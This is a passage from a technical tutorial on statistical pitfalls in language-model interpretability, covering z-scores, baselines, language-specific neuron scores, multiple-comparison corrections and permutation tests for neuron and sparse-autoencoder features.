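If you use a normal table to convert a z-score of 5 into a probability, the result could be wrong by a factor of more than 100,000. Even the neurons with smooth exponential activations, which have no special group of strong responses, exceed a z-score of 5 thousands of times in a million tokens.

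Cantelli's inequality also limits how high a z-score can be. One activation is 1/N of a dataset of N activations, so 1/N ≤ 1/(1 + z²), and z is at most √(N − 1). With a million tokens, no activation from the baseline can score above 1,000. With 26 images, none can score above 5, however strongly a neuron responds to one of them. A fixed cut-off therefore means something different in a small dataset than in a large one.

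### When the baseline barely varies

When the standard deviation is near zero, even a trivial difference from the mean gives a large z-score. Suppose neuron V's activations are normally distributed around 10 with a standard deviation of 0.001. An activation of 10.01 has a z-score of 10, though it is only 0.1% above the mean. If a neuron never varies on the baseline, its standard deviation is zero and the z-score is undefined. This easily happens to a sparse autoencoder feature on a baseline of a few thousand tokens.

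One remedy is a **floor**, which replaces any standard deviation below a chosen minimum with that minimum. Single-cell researchers use related rules, such as the two-spike minimum. Rey and colleagues also required the firing rate to cross a threshold that was never below 5 spikes per second, however quiet the neuron. *Rapid Encoding of New Memories by Individual Neurons in the Human Brain* combines a rank test with a minimum median rate of 2 spikes per second after the picture appears. *Single‐Neuron Responses to Odor‐Related Words in the Human Amygdala* keeps only units that average at least 2 spikes per second over all trials.

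Excluding quiet units can remove the most selective ones. The Jennifer Aniston unit fired about five spikes for each of 7 pictures out of 87, and almost none for the rest. That averages about 0.4 spikes per picture, or roughly 0.6 per second over the response window, so the last rule would probably have excluded it.

Spikes come in whole numbers, but activations have no natural unit, so a floor on their standard deviation makes the z-score depend on scale again. With a floor of 0.1, neuron A's z-score falls from 100 to 20. If A's activations were a hundred times smaller and its output weights a hundred times larger, it would have the same effect on the model but a z-score of only 0.2. Multiplying activations by the length of the output weight vector before applying the floor avoids this problem.

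A median-based z-score replaces the mean with the median, and the standard deviation with 1.4826 times the median absolute deviation (the median distance from the median). The factor of 1.4826 makes the result match the standard deviation for normal data. A median-based score helps when very large activations on a few tokens inflate the standard deviation. Suppose neuron W outputs 200 on the first token of each 128-token excerpt and is otherwise normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. An activation of 5 on a later token has an ordinary z-score of about 0.2, but a median-based score of 4.9.

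But if more than half of a neuron's activations are exactly zero, the median absolute deviation is zero too. Median-based scores are therefore undefined for most sparse autoencoder features and for any ReLU neuron active on less than half of tokens. They work better for gated and GELU neurons, though they don't help with V, whose normal behaviour is small fluctuations.

A percentile gives the share of baseline activations that lie below a given activation. It doesn't require a standard deviation, and it shows directly how rare an activation is. Neuron A's activation of 2, for example, is higher than 99.99% of its baseline. Percentiles can also compare a neuron with the rest of its layer, and Gurnee and colleagues used them to put statistics from different layers and models on one scale.

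Percentiles don't measure how far an activation is from the baseline. Once an activation exceeds every baseline value, making it a thousand times larger doesn't change its percentile. Percentiles also don't distinguish important differences from trivial ones, so V's activation of 10.01 ranks at the top.

| Activation | z-score | z-score with a floor of 0.1 | Median-based score | Share of baseline below |
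|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 from neuron A | 100 | 20 | undefined | 99.99% |
| 0.02 from A at a hundredth of the scale | 100 | 0.2 | undefined | 99.99% |
| 10.01 from neuron V | 10 | 0.1 | 10 | almost 100% |
| 5 from neuron W | 0.2 | 0.2 | 4.9 | 99.2% |

**Log rates.** For a neuron that is usually silent, it may be better to compare how often it is active rather than how strongly. If a neuron is active on 100 of 10,000 tokens in the texts of interest and on 100 of a million baseline tokens, its rate is 100 times higher in those texts, and the base-10 logarithm of the ratio is 2. A rate 100 times lower would give −2. Unlike a z-score, this comparison doesn't use a standard deviation.

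Rare neurons are still a problem, because a neuron active once in the texts of interest and never in the baseline has an infinite ratio. Adding a small constant to both rates fixes this. If the constant is half an activation per 10,000 tokens, the ratio becomes 3 for the neuron with a single activation and 67 for the one with 100, which ranks them more sensibly. However, the size of the constant and the threshold for being active are both judgement calls. Log rates also don't measure activation strength. Neuron V is active on every token, so its log ratio is zero for any text, even one on which its activation doubles.

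## How does the choice of baseline change which neurons look unusual?

Neurons ranked by how unusual they look can come out in opposite orders under two reasonable baselines. Suppose neurons X and Y each output either 2 or 0, and each is active on 1% of tokens in general web text. On computer code, X is active on 40% of tokens and Y on 0.5%. On one Python prompt, X is active on 45% of tokens and Y on 10%.

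By the previous section's formulas for on/off neurons, X and Y both have a mean of 0.02 and a standard deviation of 0.199 on web text. On the prompt, X has a mean of 0.9 and Y has a mean of 0.2, which are 0.88/0.199 = 4.4 and 0.18/0.199 = 0.9 standard deviations above their web means. On code, X has a mean of 0.8 and a standard deviation of 0.98, while Y has a mean of 0.01 and a standard deviation of 0.141.

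| | Neuron X | Neuron Y |
|---|---|---|
| Active on web text | 1% | 1% |
| Active on code | 40% | 0.5% |
| Active on the Python prompt | 45% | 10% |
| Prompt mean, in standard deviations above the web baseline | 4.4 | 0.9 |
| Prompt mean, in standard deviations above the code baseline | 0.1 | 1.35 |

X looks far more unusual than Y when the baseline is web text, mainly because the prompt is code. But when the baseline is other code, X looks ordinary and Y stands out. Y may be responding to something that most code lacks, such as a rare library or a comment in Korean. The ratios of activity rates reverse too, so the z-score formula isn't the cause. X is 45 times as active on the prompt as on web text, and Y is 10 times as active. Compared with other code, the ratios are 1.1 for X and 20 for Y.

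Web text is a good baseline for finding out what kind of text the model is processing. Text from the same domain as the prompt is better for finding out what distinguishes the prompt from others like it. But neurons that respond to the whole domain don't look unusual against a baseline from that domain, so a researcher who compares a code prompt with other code would miss neurons that detect code in general.

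### Mixing domains

Many collections of web text include some code, which changes both the mean and the standard deviation. If a share w of the baseline comes from code, its mean is the weighted average of the two domains' means, and its variance is

σ² = (1 − w)σ₁² + wσ₂² + w(1 − w)(μ₁ − μ₂)²,

where μ₁ and σ₁ describe the neuron on web text, and μ₂ and σ₂ describe it on code. The last term comes from the distance between the two means. For X and Y, the prompt means have these z-scores:

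| Share of code in the baseline | Neuron X | Neuron Y |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 4.4 | 0.90 |
| 1% | 3.7 | 0.91 |
| 10% | 1.9 | 0.93 |
| 50% | 0.6 | 1.07 |
| 100% | 0.1 | 1.35 |

A baseline with only 10% code cuts X's score by more than half. The order reverses when code makes up about 29% of the baseline. Two researchers who both describe their baseline as general text could therefore get quite different results.

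A baseline that mixes domains can also make an unusual activation look typical. Suppose a neuron's activations average 0 on web text and 5 on code, with a standard deviation of 0.5 in each. In an equal mixture, the mean is 2.5 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 + 6.25), or about 2.55. An activation of 2.5 then has a z-score of 0, although it is five standard deviations from the neuron's mean in either domain. Computing the mean and standard deviation separately for each domain avoids this problem.

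### Matched pairs

To study one property, a researcher can build pairs of inputs that differ only in that property, such as the same sentence in the past and present tense. Subtracting a neuron's activation on one input from its activation on the other removes the effect of what the pair has in common. A neuron that detects football responds equally to both versions of a sentence about football, so the difference is zero.

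Matching also makes small effects easier to see. If a neuron's activations have standard deviations σ₁ and σ₂ on the two versions and a correlation of ρ between them, the variance of the difference is σ₁² + σ₂² − 2ρσ₁σ₂. Suppose both standard deviations are 1, the correlation is 0.95, and the means differ by 0.3. Without matching, the difference is only 0.3 standard deviations. The paired differences have a standard deviation of √0.1, or about 0.32, so with matching the same difference is 0.95 standard deviations.

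*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* used a looser kind of matching by giving the model the same task, finding antonyms, in several languages. Several neurons perfectly separated the Arabic prompts from all the others. Because the task stayed the same, different subject matter alone could not explain why these neurons stood out. However, no neuron controlled the output language by itself.

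### Matched positions

A short prompt consists entirely of early tokens, while most tokens in a long baseline text come later, so a neuron that is active mainly on early tokens can look unusual on any short prompt. Suppose a neuron is equally active on the first 20 tokens of every text and inactive on the rest. In a baseline of 1,000-token texts, it is active on 2% of tokens, so its z-score when active is √(0.98/0.02) = 7. The neuron will score 7 on every token of a 20-token prompt, whatever the prompt is about.

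Comparing the prompt only with the first 20 tokens of the baseline texts solves this, because the neuron is always active there too. More generally, the baseline for a token at position p can be the neuron's mean and standard deviation at position p in other texts. This also corrects for the positional neurons found in OPT and the extreme activations on first tokens.

Computing a separate baseline for each position leaves less data for each one. The 3.1 million tokens behind the Neuronpedia page for Llama-3.1-8B provide only 24,576 activations per position. That is enough for a neuron active on 10% of tokens, but a neuron active on 0.01% would have only two or three active tokens per position. A compromise is to treat the first few positions separately and group later ones into bands. If the prompt is in a chat format, the baseline texts should begin with the same markers, or neurons that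 respond to the markers will stand out on every prompt.

### An earlier version of the model

Running the same inputs through a model before and after further training shows which neurons the training affected. A neuron that was already very active on these inputs will look unremarkable if its activations stayed the same. This comparison requires each neuron to have a counterpart in the other version. Fine-tuning preserves this correspondence, but retraining from scratch does not, so Gurnee and colleagues had to match neurons by correlation.

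Fine-tuning can change a neuron's activations without changing its weights, because changes in an earlier layer can alter its inputs. Comparing weights can therefore select different neurons than comparing activations. In *Language-Specific Neurons*, Tang, Luo and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned separate copies of a model on instructions in different languages, then looked for weights that changed little for one or two languages but a lot for the others. Setting those weights to zero produced no clear language-specific pattern of damage.

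### Scoring how specific a neuron is to a language

Searches for language-specific neurons show how much the baseline matters, because the baseline for each language is the other languages in the study. The best-known score is language activation probability entropy, or LAPE, which Tang and colleagues introduced. They calculate it in three steps:

1. For each language k, find p_k, the fraction of tokens on which the neuron is active. For gated neurons, "active" means that the gate branch is above zero.
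2. Divide each fraction by the sum of all of them, so that the results q_k add up to 1.
3. Calculate the entropy, H = −Σ q_k ln q_k.

The entropy is 0 if the neuron is active in only one language, and rises to the logarithm of the number of languages if it is equally active in all of them. Low scores therefore indicate language-specific neurons. The table shows four hypothetical neurons, first with three languages and then with Chinese added.

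| Neuron | English | French | Japanese | Entropy | Chinese | Entropy with Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Character neuron | 2% | 2% | 60% | 0.28 | 60% | 0.84 |
| French neuron | 5% | 60% | 5% | 0.51 | 5% | 0.72 |
| General neuron | 60% | 60% | 60% | 1.10 | 60% | 1.39 |
| Nearly silent neuron | 0% | 0% | 0.1% | 0 | 0% | 0 |

For the character neuron, which responds to characters common to Japanese and Chinese, the first three fractions add up to 0.64. Dividing each by this sum gives shares of 0.031, 0.031 and 0.938, which have an entropy of 0.28. The nearly silent neuron has the lowest possible entropy, although it is active on only one Japanese token in a thousand. To exclude such neurons, Tang and colleagues require the fraction active to exceed a threshold in at least one language. The threshold is the 95th percentile of all activation probabilities, which was 0.515 for the 70-billion-parameter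 LLaMA-2. They then select the 1% of neurons with the lowest entropy.

Adding Chinese triples the character neuron's entropy, although its activity in the first three languages has not changed. Its entropy was lower than the French neuron's and is now higher. Because the method selects a fixed share of neurons, the character neuron could drop out of the selection and the French neuron could take its place. Adding Spanish instead could have the opposite effect if the French neuron is also active on Spanish.

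### How the set of languages affects real results

Tang and colleagues found that about 25% of the neurons they identified for Chinese and Japanese belonged to both languages, probably because the languages share characters. Gurgurov, Trinley and colleagues (2025), in *Language Arithmetics*, calculated the score over 21 languages. In Llama-3.1-8B, Swedish and Danish shared 290 neurons, about three quarters of each language's total. If the comparison had not included Danish or another close relative, many of these neurons could have looked specific to Swedish. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025), which applies the score to sparse autoencoder features, notes that a unit active in several languages can still count as language-specific if its entropy is low enough.

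Programming languages are an extreme case. *How Programming Concepts and Neurons Are Shared in Code Language Models* calculated the score for 11 programming languages and English. For C# and Java, which resemble several of the others, it was hard to find neurons whose removal did not also harm other programming languages. English was much easier to isolate from programming languages than it is from French or Chinese. Removing English neurons did little harm to the programming languages, but the paper describes English as the difficult case among natural languages because removing its neurons tends to affect the others.

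The neurons selected by the score affect the model's language abilities. Tang and colleagues set them to zero in the largest LLaMA-2, one language at a time, and had GPT-4 rate the model's answers out of 10. Removing Chinese neurons lowered the average rating for Chinese from 4.30 to 2.46, and for Japanese from 2.86 to 2.31. When they removed random neurons instead, the ratings were 4.18 for Chinese and 2.99 for Japanese. They also tried selecting neurons by an entropy based on mean activation, and removing those neurons did more damage to other languages.

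### Language or script?

A neuron that responds to Hindi but not to English could be detecting the Hindi language or just its script. Verma, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure* by identifying language-specific neurons and sparse autoencoder features separately for the same sentences in their native script and in Latin letters. They measured the overlap between the two sets as the number of units in both divided by the number in either.

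For languages not normally written in Latin script, the overlap was typically below 0.3, and the overlap with English units was close to zero. Shuffling the words within each sentence had much less effect. For languages with distinctive scripts, such as Chinese, Thai and Korean, the overlap between the original and shuffled versions was often above 0.7. Many units that look specific to a language therefore seem to depend more on its characters or words than on its grammar.

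The matching was imperfect, because changing the script also changes the tokens. The Latin versions came from an automatic transliterator, and people may write these languages differently online, so the model may have seen little similar text in training. Selection thresholds may also exaggerate the difference, since a unit that just misses the cutoff for one version counts as absent. But the difference is too large to treat most of these units as detectors of a language regardless of script. It also fits Gurgurov and colleagues' finding that languages in non-Latin scripts have more specific neurons than languages in Latin script, and share few neurons with them.

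### The 2025 criticism and the percentile rule

Mondal, Sen and colleagues (2025), in *Language-specific Neurons Do Not Facilitate Cross-Lingual Transfer*, raised two objections to the entropy score. The score depends on which languages are in the set, and it treats all negative activations as inactive, although they may carry information. Tang and colleagues had acknowledged part of the first problem, noting that the score is meaningless with only one language. The second objection has a precedent in an earlier method, described in *The Transfer Neurons Hypothesis* (2025), which ranks neurons by how well their activations identify a language and takes neurons from both the top and the bottom of the ranking.

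Mondal and colleagues propose counting how often a neuron's activation exceeds the 90th percentile rather than zero, and choosing the neurons with the highest counts for each language. As printed, the formula uses the 90th percentile of the same neuron's activations in the same language. About 10% of activations exceed that value by definition, so all neurons would get nearly the same count.

Their description of the rule refers to the "overall activation distribution", which could mean a threshold based on many neurons. That threshold would not depend on other languages, but it would favour neurons with large activations in every language, such as neuron C. If the threshold were based on one neuron's activations across several languages, it would again depend on which languages were included. The rule can't avoid this trade-off, because a neuron is specific to a language only in comparison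 with other languages.

Mondal and colleagues also tested whether language-specific neurons could help a model apply what it learned in English to other languages. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 and Mistral Nemo on two tasks in English: judging whether one sentence follows from another, and finding the answer to a question in a passage. They tested the models in other languages while replacing the activations of each test language's neurons with the mean, a high or low percentile, or zero.

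The replacements did not help consistently. On the sentence task, overall gains were below one percentage point. Setting the entropy score's neurons to their mean changed Llama's accuracy from 75.0% to 75.2% in Hindi and from 80.5% to 79.5% in Vietnamese. On question answering, the percentile rule raised Llama's exact-match score from 56 to 61 in Chinese but lowered it from 38 to 34 in Hindi. The same replacement with the entropy score's neurons lowered the Chinese score from 56 to 10. Fine-tuning only the language-specific neurons did not help either, and fine-tuning random neurons gave similar results.

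Replacement may be part of the problem, because it gives a neuron the same activation on every token and so erases any other information it carries. Gurgurov and colleagues instead added each neuron's average activation in the target language to its current activation. They tested this by asking Llama simple questions in one language and trying to make it answer in another. When they also switched off the neurons of the question's language, adding activations worked in up to 55% of cases, compared with 43% for replacement. On other tasks, adding activations helped modestly or had no effect, and translation improved by up to 10%.

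Rahmanisa, Andrylie and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the Influence of Amplifying Language-Specific Neurons*, did find small gains from replacing each language-specific neuron's activation with a high value from text in its language. Average scores on a knowledge test in that language rose by 0.2 to 1.0 percentage points across six models. Amplifying neurons for a different language lowered scores on a reasoning test by 3 to 7 points. Language-specific neurons therefore seem better suited to changing the output language than to improving a model's abilities in it.

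### Zero may not switch a neuron off

Rahmanisa and colleagues also found that setting a neuron to zero can have the opposite of the intended effect. They gave three small models incomplete Indonesian sentences and compared the probabilities of the English and Indonesian answers. Setting the English neurons to zero, which was meant to make English less likely, made the English answer more likely relative to the Indonesian one on 84% to 100% of the sentences. When they instead set the neurons to the 10th percentile of their activations in the sentence, this happened on only 5% to 34%.

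This is probably because Swish and GELU neurons often output slightly negative values when inactive. An English neuron might output −0.1 on Indonesian text, so setting it to zero raises its activation. Mondal and colleagues also concluded that setting a neuron to zero does not reliably deactivate it, because setting neurons to low percentiles generally hurt performance more in their tests.

### Comparing whole distributions

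*Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* (September 2026) uses the full range of activations instead of counting the positive ones. It builds a histogram of a neuron's activations for each of seven languages, using 100,000 tokens per language, and calculates the overlap between each pair of histograms. An overlap of 1 means the two distributions are identical, and 0 means they have no values in common.

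Next, it divides the languages into two groups so that the highest overlap between languages in different groups is as low as possible, and uses that overlap as the neuron's score. It selects neurons with scores in the lowest 1% (0.40 or below for Llama-3.1-8B) and assigns each neuron to the languages in the smaller group. Unlike the entropy score, this method can find a neuron whose activations are always positive but much larger in one language.

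The character neuron shows how this changes the dependence on the set of languages. If a neuron has only two possible outputs, the overlap between two languages is 1 − |p₁ − p₂|, where p₁ and p₂ are its fractions active. The character neuron's overlap between Japanese and English is 1 − 0.58 = 0.42, which just misses the cutoff. If Chinese is added, it joins Japanese in one group, and the score stays at 0.42. But if the neuron were active on 30% of a new language's tokens, that language would overlap substantially with both groups, and the score would rise to 0.70. The method therefore handles closely related languages better, but its results still depend on which languages the researcher includes.

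In Llama-3.1-8B, the paper set the activations of a language's neurons either to zero or to their means over the other six languages, then measured how much worse the model predicted text in that language. The table shows the increase in loss, where loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to the correct next token.

| Language | Neurons | Mean activation in this language | Mean in the others | Added loss, zero | Added loss, mean of the others |
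|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 188 | 0.05 | 0.69 | 0.011 | 1.466 |
| French | 780 | 1.13 | −0.03 | 0.297 | 1.208 |
| Spanish | 616 | 1.17 | −0.01 | 0.165 | 1.843 |
| Japanese | 247 | 1.07 | −0.04 | 0.834 | 1.596 |

The English neurons are close to zero on English text, so setting them to zero had almost no effect. Replacing their activations with the mean from other languages multiplied the model's perplexity on English by e¹·⁴⁶⁶, or about 4.3. Most of these neurons are better described as detectors of languages other than English. The method selects them as English neurons because their activations on English differ from those on the other languages. The entropy score selected only 61 English neurons, and setting those to zero or to the mean from other languages had almost no effect.

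This explanation doesn't fully account for the other languages. Spanish neurons have an average activation close to zero (−0.01) on other languages, yet replacing their activations with the mean from those languages did 11 times as much damage as setting them to zero. Individual neurons may have means far from zero that cancel out in the average, and some may be more active outside Spanish. The French and Spanish results don't support the paper's claim that the two interventions have similar effects for every language except English.

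To test whether large changes in activation damage the model regardless of which neurons they affect, the paper shifted random neurons from the same layers by the same number of standard deviations. This increased loss by an average of 0.013, both in the target language and in the others, compared with 1.198 for the language neurons. The size of the shift alone therefore doesn't explain the damage.

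The paper also tested whether changing the values of English neurons could change the language of the model's output. Each test set neurons for the original language to their mean in other languages, and neurons for the new language to their mean in that language. In switches from English to another language, the model produced the intended language 75% of the time using English neurons with negative means on English text, compared with 15% using those with positive means. In switches to English, the success rates were 71% with the negative-mean neurons and 96% with the positive-mean ones.

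Separating neurons specific to one language from those shared by several can leave out neurons that matter to a language, as happened with Chinese. The method found only 27 neurons specific to Chinese, and changing them had almost no effect. But it found 232 shared by Chinese and Japanese, and replacing their activations with their mean from other languages raised the loss by 1.24 for Chinese and 0.92 for Japanese. If the study had not included Japanese, the method might have classed many of these neurons as specific to Chinese.

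The two methods also differ in how well they work on the product of a gated neuron's two branches instead of the gate alone. In Llama-3.1-8B, the gate branch is positive on about 25% of tokens on average, and this share varies between languages. The product is positive on about 50% of tokens in every language, so the entropy score, which counts positive values, has little basis for distinguishing languages. The paper measured selectivity as the damage to the target language divided by the average damage to the others. Selecting neurons by their product while still intervening on the gate reduced the entropy score's selectivity from 22.8 to 4.5 and the distribution-aware method's from 273.7 to 193.9.

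These comparisons favour the new method partly because of how the neurons were switched off. Setting them to zero instead did more damage in Chinese and Japanese with the entropy score's neurons than with the new method's, though the entropy score also selected more neurons. The replacement values also depend on the baseline. For a French neuron, the baseline is the mean over only six other languages, including Spanish, and adding Italian or Portuguese could change both which neurons count as French and which values replace their activations.

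## How many neurons would look unusual by chance?

A search over enough neurons will find large test statistics even if no neuron has a real difference in activation. Suppose a researcher randomly divides a collection of texts into two groups and compares each neuron's mean activation between the groups. GPT2-medium has 98,304 neurons, and any differences found this way are due to chance. If the test statistics (differences in means divided by their standard errors) follow a standard normal distribution, each has a 0.27% chance of exceeding 3 in absolute value, so about 265 neurons will do so. About 6 will exceed 4, and the largest will typically be about 4.5.

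These expected counts hold even if the neurons aren't independent. But correlated neurons tend to cross a threshold together, so the actual count can be far from 265 in either direction.

The counts assume a normal distribution, which is a poor approximation for rarely active neurons and short texts. Suppose every neuron is active on one token in 10,000, always with the same strength, and the researcher compares a 100-token prompt with a very large baseline. A single active token puts a neuron's mean on the prompt 9.9 standard errors above its baseline mean. About 1% of neurons will be active on the prompt at least once by chance, so nearly 1,000 of the 98,304 will be at least 9.9 standard errors above baseline.

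### Correcting for the number of tests

In 2009, researchers showed photographs of people in social situations to a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, and a standard analysis without a correction for multiple comparisons found places in its brain that seemed to respond to the people's emotions. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) deliberately repeats the mistake with a language model, running 300 sentences from film reviews through a BERT model with random weights. Directions in several layers correlate with sentiment at p < 0.05. (A p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if there were no real effect.) According to the paper, these correlations are not expected to survive a correction.

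The simplest correction is **Bonferroni's**, which divides the acceptable chance of error by the number of tests. To keep the chance of even one false positive below 5%, each neuron needs a p-value below 0.05/98,304, or about 0.0000005. A normal test statistic must exceed 5.02 in absolute value to meet this threshold. The correction works no matter how the neurons are correlated, because the chance of at least one event happening is never more than the sum of the events' individual chances. But it misses many real effects. A neuron whose statistic averages 4 over repeated experiments would pass only about 15% of the time.

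A less strict approach is to control the **false discovery rate**, the expected share of false positives among the selected neurons. The usual method is the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure. Sort the m p-values from smallest to largest, and compare the i-th with i × q/m, where q is the acceptable rate. Find the last p-value that is no larger than its threshold, then select that neuron and all those before it. With ten neurons and q = 0.05, the first five steps might look like this:

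| Rank | p-value | Threshold | Within threshold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.005 | yes |
| 2 | 0.012 | 0.010 | no |
| 3 | 0.014 | 0.015 | yes |
| 4 | 0.035 | 0.020 | no |
| 5 | 0.041 | 0.025 | no |

If the other five p-values are all above 0.05, the third is the last to pass, so the procedure selects the first three neurons, including the second, which missed its own threshold. Bonferroni would select only the first neuron, and a plain cut-off of 0.05 would select the first five.

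The i-th threshold is i × q/m because, if none of the m neurons had a real effect, about m × (i × q/m) = iq of them would have p-values below it by chance, which is a fraction q of the i neurons selected. With 98,304 neurons and 1,000 selections at q = 0.05, the cut-off is a statistic of about 3.5 instead of 5.02, and on average at most 50 of the 1,000 are false positives.

This guarantee applies to the whole list, so a researcher who picks the ten most interesting neurons from the 1,000 could easily end up with more than 5% false positives. The guarantee also requires the tests to be independent or positively dependent in a particular way. The Benjamini–Yekutieli version allows any dependence, but with this many neurons its thresholds are about 12 times stricter.

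*Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data* (Carlson, 2025) controls the chance of making k or more false discoveries, where the researcher chooses k. Allowing a few false discoveries makes real effects easier to find than with Bonferroni. The method uses resampling to account for correlations between features, so it doesn't have to guard against the worst possible dependence. It is intended for questions such as whether people who received some information write about different things from people who did not.

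### Large datasets make tiny differences significant

None of these corrections removes effects that are real but negligible. Suppose a neuron's means on two datasets differ by d standard deviations, and each dataset has n independent tokens. The standard error of the difference is √(2/n) standard deviations, so the expected test statistic is

d / √(2/n) = d × √(n/2).

For a fixed difference in a neuron's mean activation between two datasets, the expected test statistic grows with the square root of the sample size. If the difference is 0.01 standard deviations (d = 0.01), the expected statistic is 0.7 with 10,000 tokens per dataset, 7.1 with a million and 71 with 100 million. It reaches the Bonferroni cut-off of 5.02 at about 500,000 tokens per dataset. Yet if the activations are normally distributed, a random token from the dataset with the higher mean has a higher activation than a random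 token from the other dataset only 50.3% of the time.

Almost any two real datasets differ a little in punctuation, length or topic, so with enough tokens most neurons will show a statistically significant difference. Researchers can also require a minimum effect size. For rarely active neurons such as neuron S, a minimum ratio of activity rates works better than a minimum standardised mean difference.

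### Tokens from one text are not independent

The formula above treats every token as a separate piece of evidence, although activations tend to cluster within texts. Suppose each text has L tokens, any two activations from the same text have a correlation of ρ, and activations from different texts are uncorrelated. The sum over a text has L variances of σ² and L(L − 1) covariances of ρσ². Dividing by L² gives the variance of the text's mean:

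(σ²/L) × [1 + (L − 1)ρ].

The part before the brackets is the variance for independent tokens. With 1,000 tokens per text and a correlation of 0.05, the part in brackets is 1 + 999 × 0.05, or about 51. The true standard error is therefore about 7.1 (√51) times the one that assumes independence, so a test statistic calculated as 5 should be about 0.7.

Even with no real effects, about 47,000 of the 98,304 neurons would then exceed the Bonferroni cut-off. Correcting for the number of tests is useless if the p-values are this wrong. Even a correlation of 0.001 would double the variance.

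Longer texts help very little. At a correlation of 0.05, a 1,000-token text gives as much information as about 20 independent tokens, compared with about 17 for a 100-token text. Collecting more texts is therefore much better than collecting longer ones. In real text, the correlation usually falls with the distance between tokens, so these figures are only a guide.

### Testing whole texts

The simplest remedy is to pool the activations within each text, for example by taking their mean, and compare the texts. With 1,000 contracts and 1,000 recipes, the sample size is 1,000 per group, regardless of how many tokens the texts contain. The variation between text means already includes the effect of correlation within texts. Carlson does this by recording only whether each of about 10,000 sparse autoencoder features is active anywhere in a text.

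A permutation test also avoids the normal approximation. The researcher shuffles the labels "contract" and "recipe" among the texts, recalculates the statistic, and repeats this B times. The p-value is

p = (1 + number of shuffles with a statistic at least as large as the real one) / (B + 1).

All the tokens in a text must keep the same label when labels are shuffled. Shuffling labels token by token would break up the correlation within texts and make the shuffled statistics too small. If several texts come from the same author or template, the labels should be shuffled by author or template instead.

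With B shuffles, the smallest possible p-value is 1/(B + 1), so reaching the Bonferroni cut-off for a single neuron would take almost two million shuffles. About 1,000 are enough if we instead record only the largest statistic among all 98,304 neurons in each shuffle, and count a result from the unshuffled data as significant if it exceeds 95% of these maxima. This threshold corrects for the number of neurons, and it reflects their correlations because each shuffle includes all of them. More shuffles can't make up for a shortage of texts. Ten texts can be split into two labelled groups of five in only 252 ways, so a two-sided p-value can't be below 2/252, or about 0.008.

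### Selected neurons look stronger than they are

The largest statistic among the neurons is probably inflated by chance. In the random split at the start of this section, the top statistic is typically about 4.5. With 100 texts in each group, that corresponds to a standardised mean difference of 4.5 × √(2/100), or 0.64, which looks substantial even though the neuron's expected difference on new texts is zero.

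Selecting neurons by a threshold also exaggerates real effects. Suppose a neuron's statistic averages 3 over repeated experiments. In the rare experiments where it exceeds the threshold of 5.02, it averages 5.4, so the estimated effect is about 1.8 times the true one. The exaggeration is worse for weak effects and small datasets, because a neuron then needs a larger chance fluctuation to pass the threshold.

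Held-out data corrects the exaggeration. Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, chose features on 7,063 prompts, partly with the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, then estimated their effects on 1,755 others. All tokens from a text should stay on the same side of the split, since otherwise the same chance patterns would appear in the test data.

Testing on held-out data doesn't rule out a systematic difference that both halves of the data share. If all the contracts come from one website, a neuron that detects the website's page header will pass the test on held-out contracts too. Guo and colleagues compared prompts only with others that had the same task, answer and length. When they pooled all the prompts for a task, differences between answers and lengths typically accounted for most of the association between a feature and the model's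 output.

### A search with 416,768 comparisons

Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, used feature statistics to predict, before training, what a model would learn from a dataset. Each example in the dataset, Dolci, has a prompt, a preferred response and a rejected one. They ran 259,842 examples through a version of Llama-3.1-8B with a sparse autoencoder of about 65,000 features. For each response, they reduced a feature's activations to the maximum and the fraction active, which they call the firing frequency, so a response of 1,000 tokens counts as one observation.

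They grouped features that tended to be active together into 814 clusters. They also grouped examples with similar responses into 512 clusters, leaving out 12,993 examples with very little feature activity. They grouped the examples using the sum of the activity in both responses, so the clusters did not depend on which response was preferred. Otherwise, the test results would partly have reflected how the clusters were made.

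Bhalla and colleagues scored a feature +1 if its firing frequency exceeded 1% only in the preferred response, −1 if only in the rejected response, and 0 otherwise. For each feature cluster, they averaged these scores over the examples inside each data cluster and compared the result with the average over all other examples. If preferred responses are longer throughout the dataset, and so activate more features, this comparison subtracts that general difference.

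There are 512 × 814 = 416,768 such comparisons. If there were no real effects and the statistics were normally distributed, about 26 would exceed 4 in absolute value. Bhalla and colleagues report Welch's statistic and the standardised mean difference for each comparison, but warn that the examples may share topics, templates or sources, and that a small effect can produce a large statistic in a large cluster. Their default ranking therefore doesn't use significance. They calculate each difference separately on the even and odd rows of the dataset, keep it if the two results have the same sign, and rank by the smaller of the two.

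The sign check is weak on its own, because half of all comparisons with no real effect would pass it. Ranking by the smaller difference is stricter, but it favours small data clusters, whose averages are noisier. The clusters range from 28 to 2,025 examples, so the default minimum of 25 excludes none of them, and the standard error in the smallest is about 8.5 times that in the largest. Near-duplicates in neighbouring rows would end up in different halves and make a chance result appear to replicate.

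Bhalla and colleagues got better evidence by training the model on the preferences and comparing its responses before and after. The predicted changes in feature clusters matched the actual ones with an R² of 0.9 (1 would be a perfect fit). A second method, which started from clusters of prompt features, reached 0.58. The search also found examples that rewarded compliance with unsafe requests, and the trained model did score lower on safety. These results support the ranking as a whole, though any single pair in it could still be a false positive.

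### Knockoffs

*Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (Enkhbayar, 2025) takes a different approach, comparing each feature with a "knockoff", an artificial variable that imitates the features' means and correlations but is generated without using the labels. A feature that predicts the label no better than its knockoff probably adds no information.

The data were 4,096 film-review sentences labelled positive or negative. From the 32,768 features of an autoencoder for the small model Pythia-70M, Enkhbayar kept the 512 with the highest mean activation and created a knockoff for each. A logistic regression then predicted the label from all 1,024 variables, with a penalty that pushes unhelpful weights to zero. Each feature's score W is the size of its weight minus the size of its knockoff's.

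For a feature that adds nothing, W is equally likely to be positive or negative. The number of features with W at or below −t therefore estimates how many useless ones have W at or above t. For a false discovery rate of 10%, the method chooses the smallest t for which

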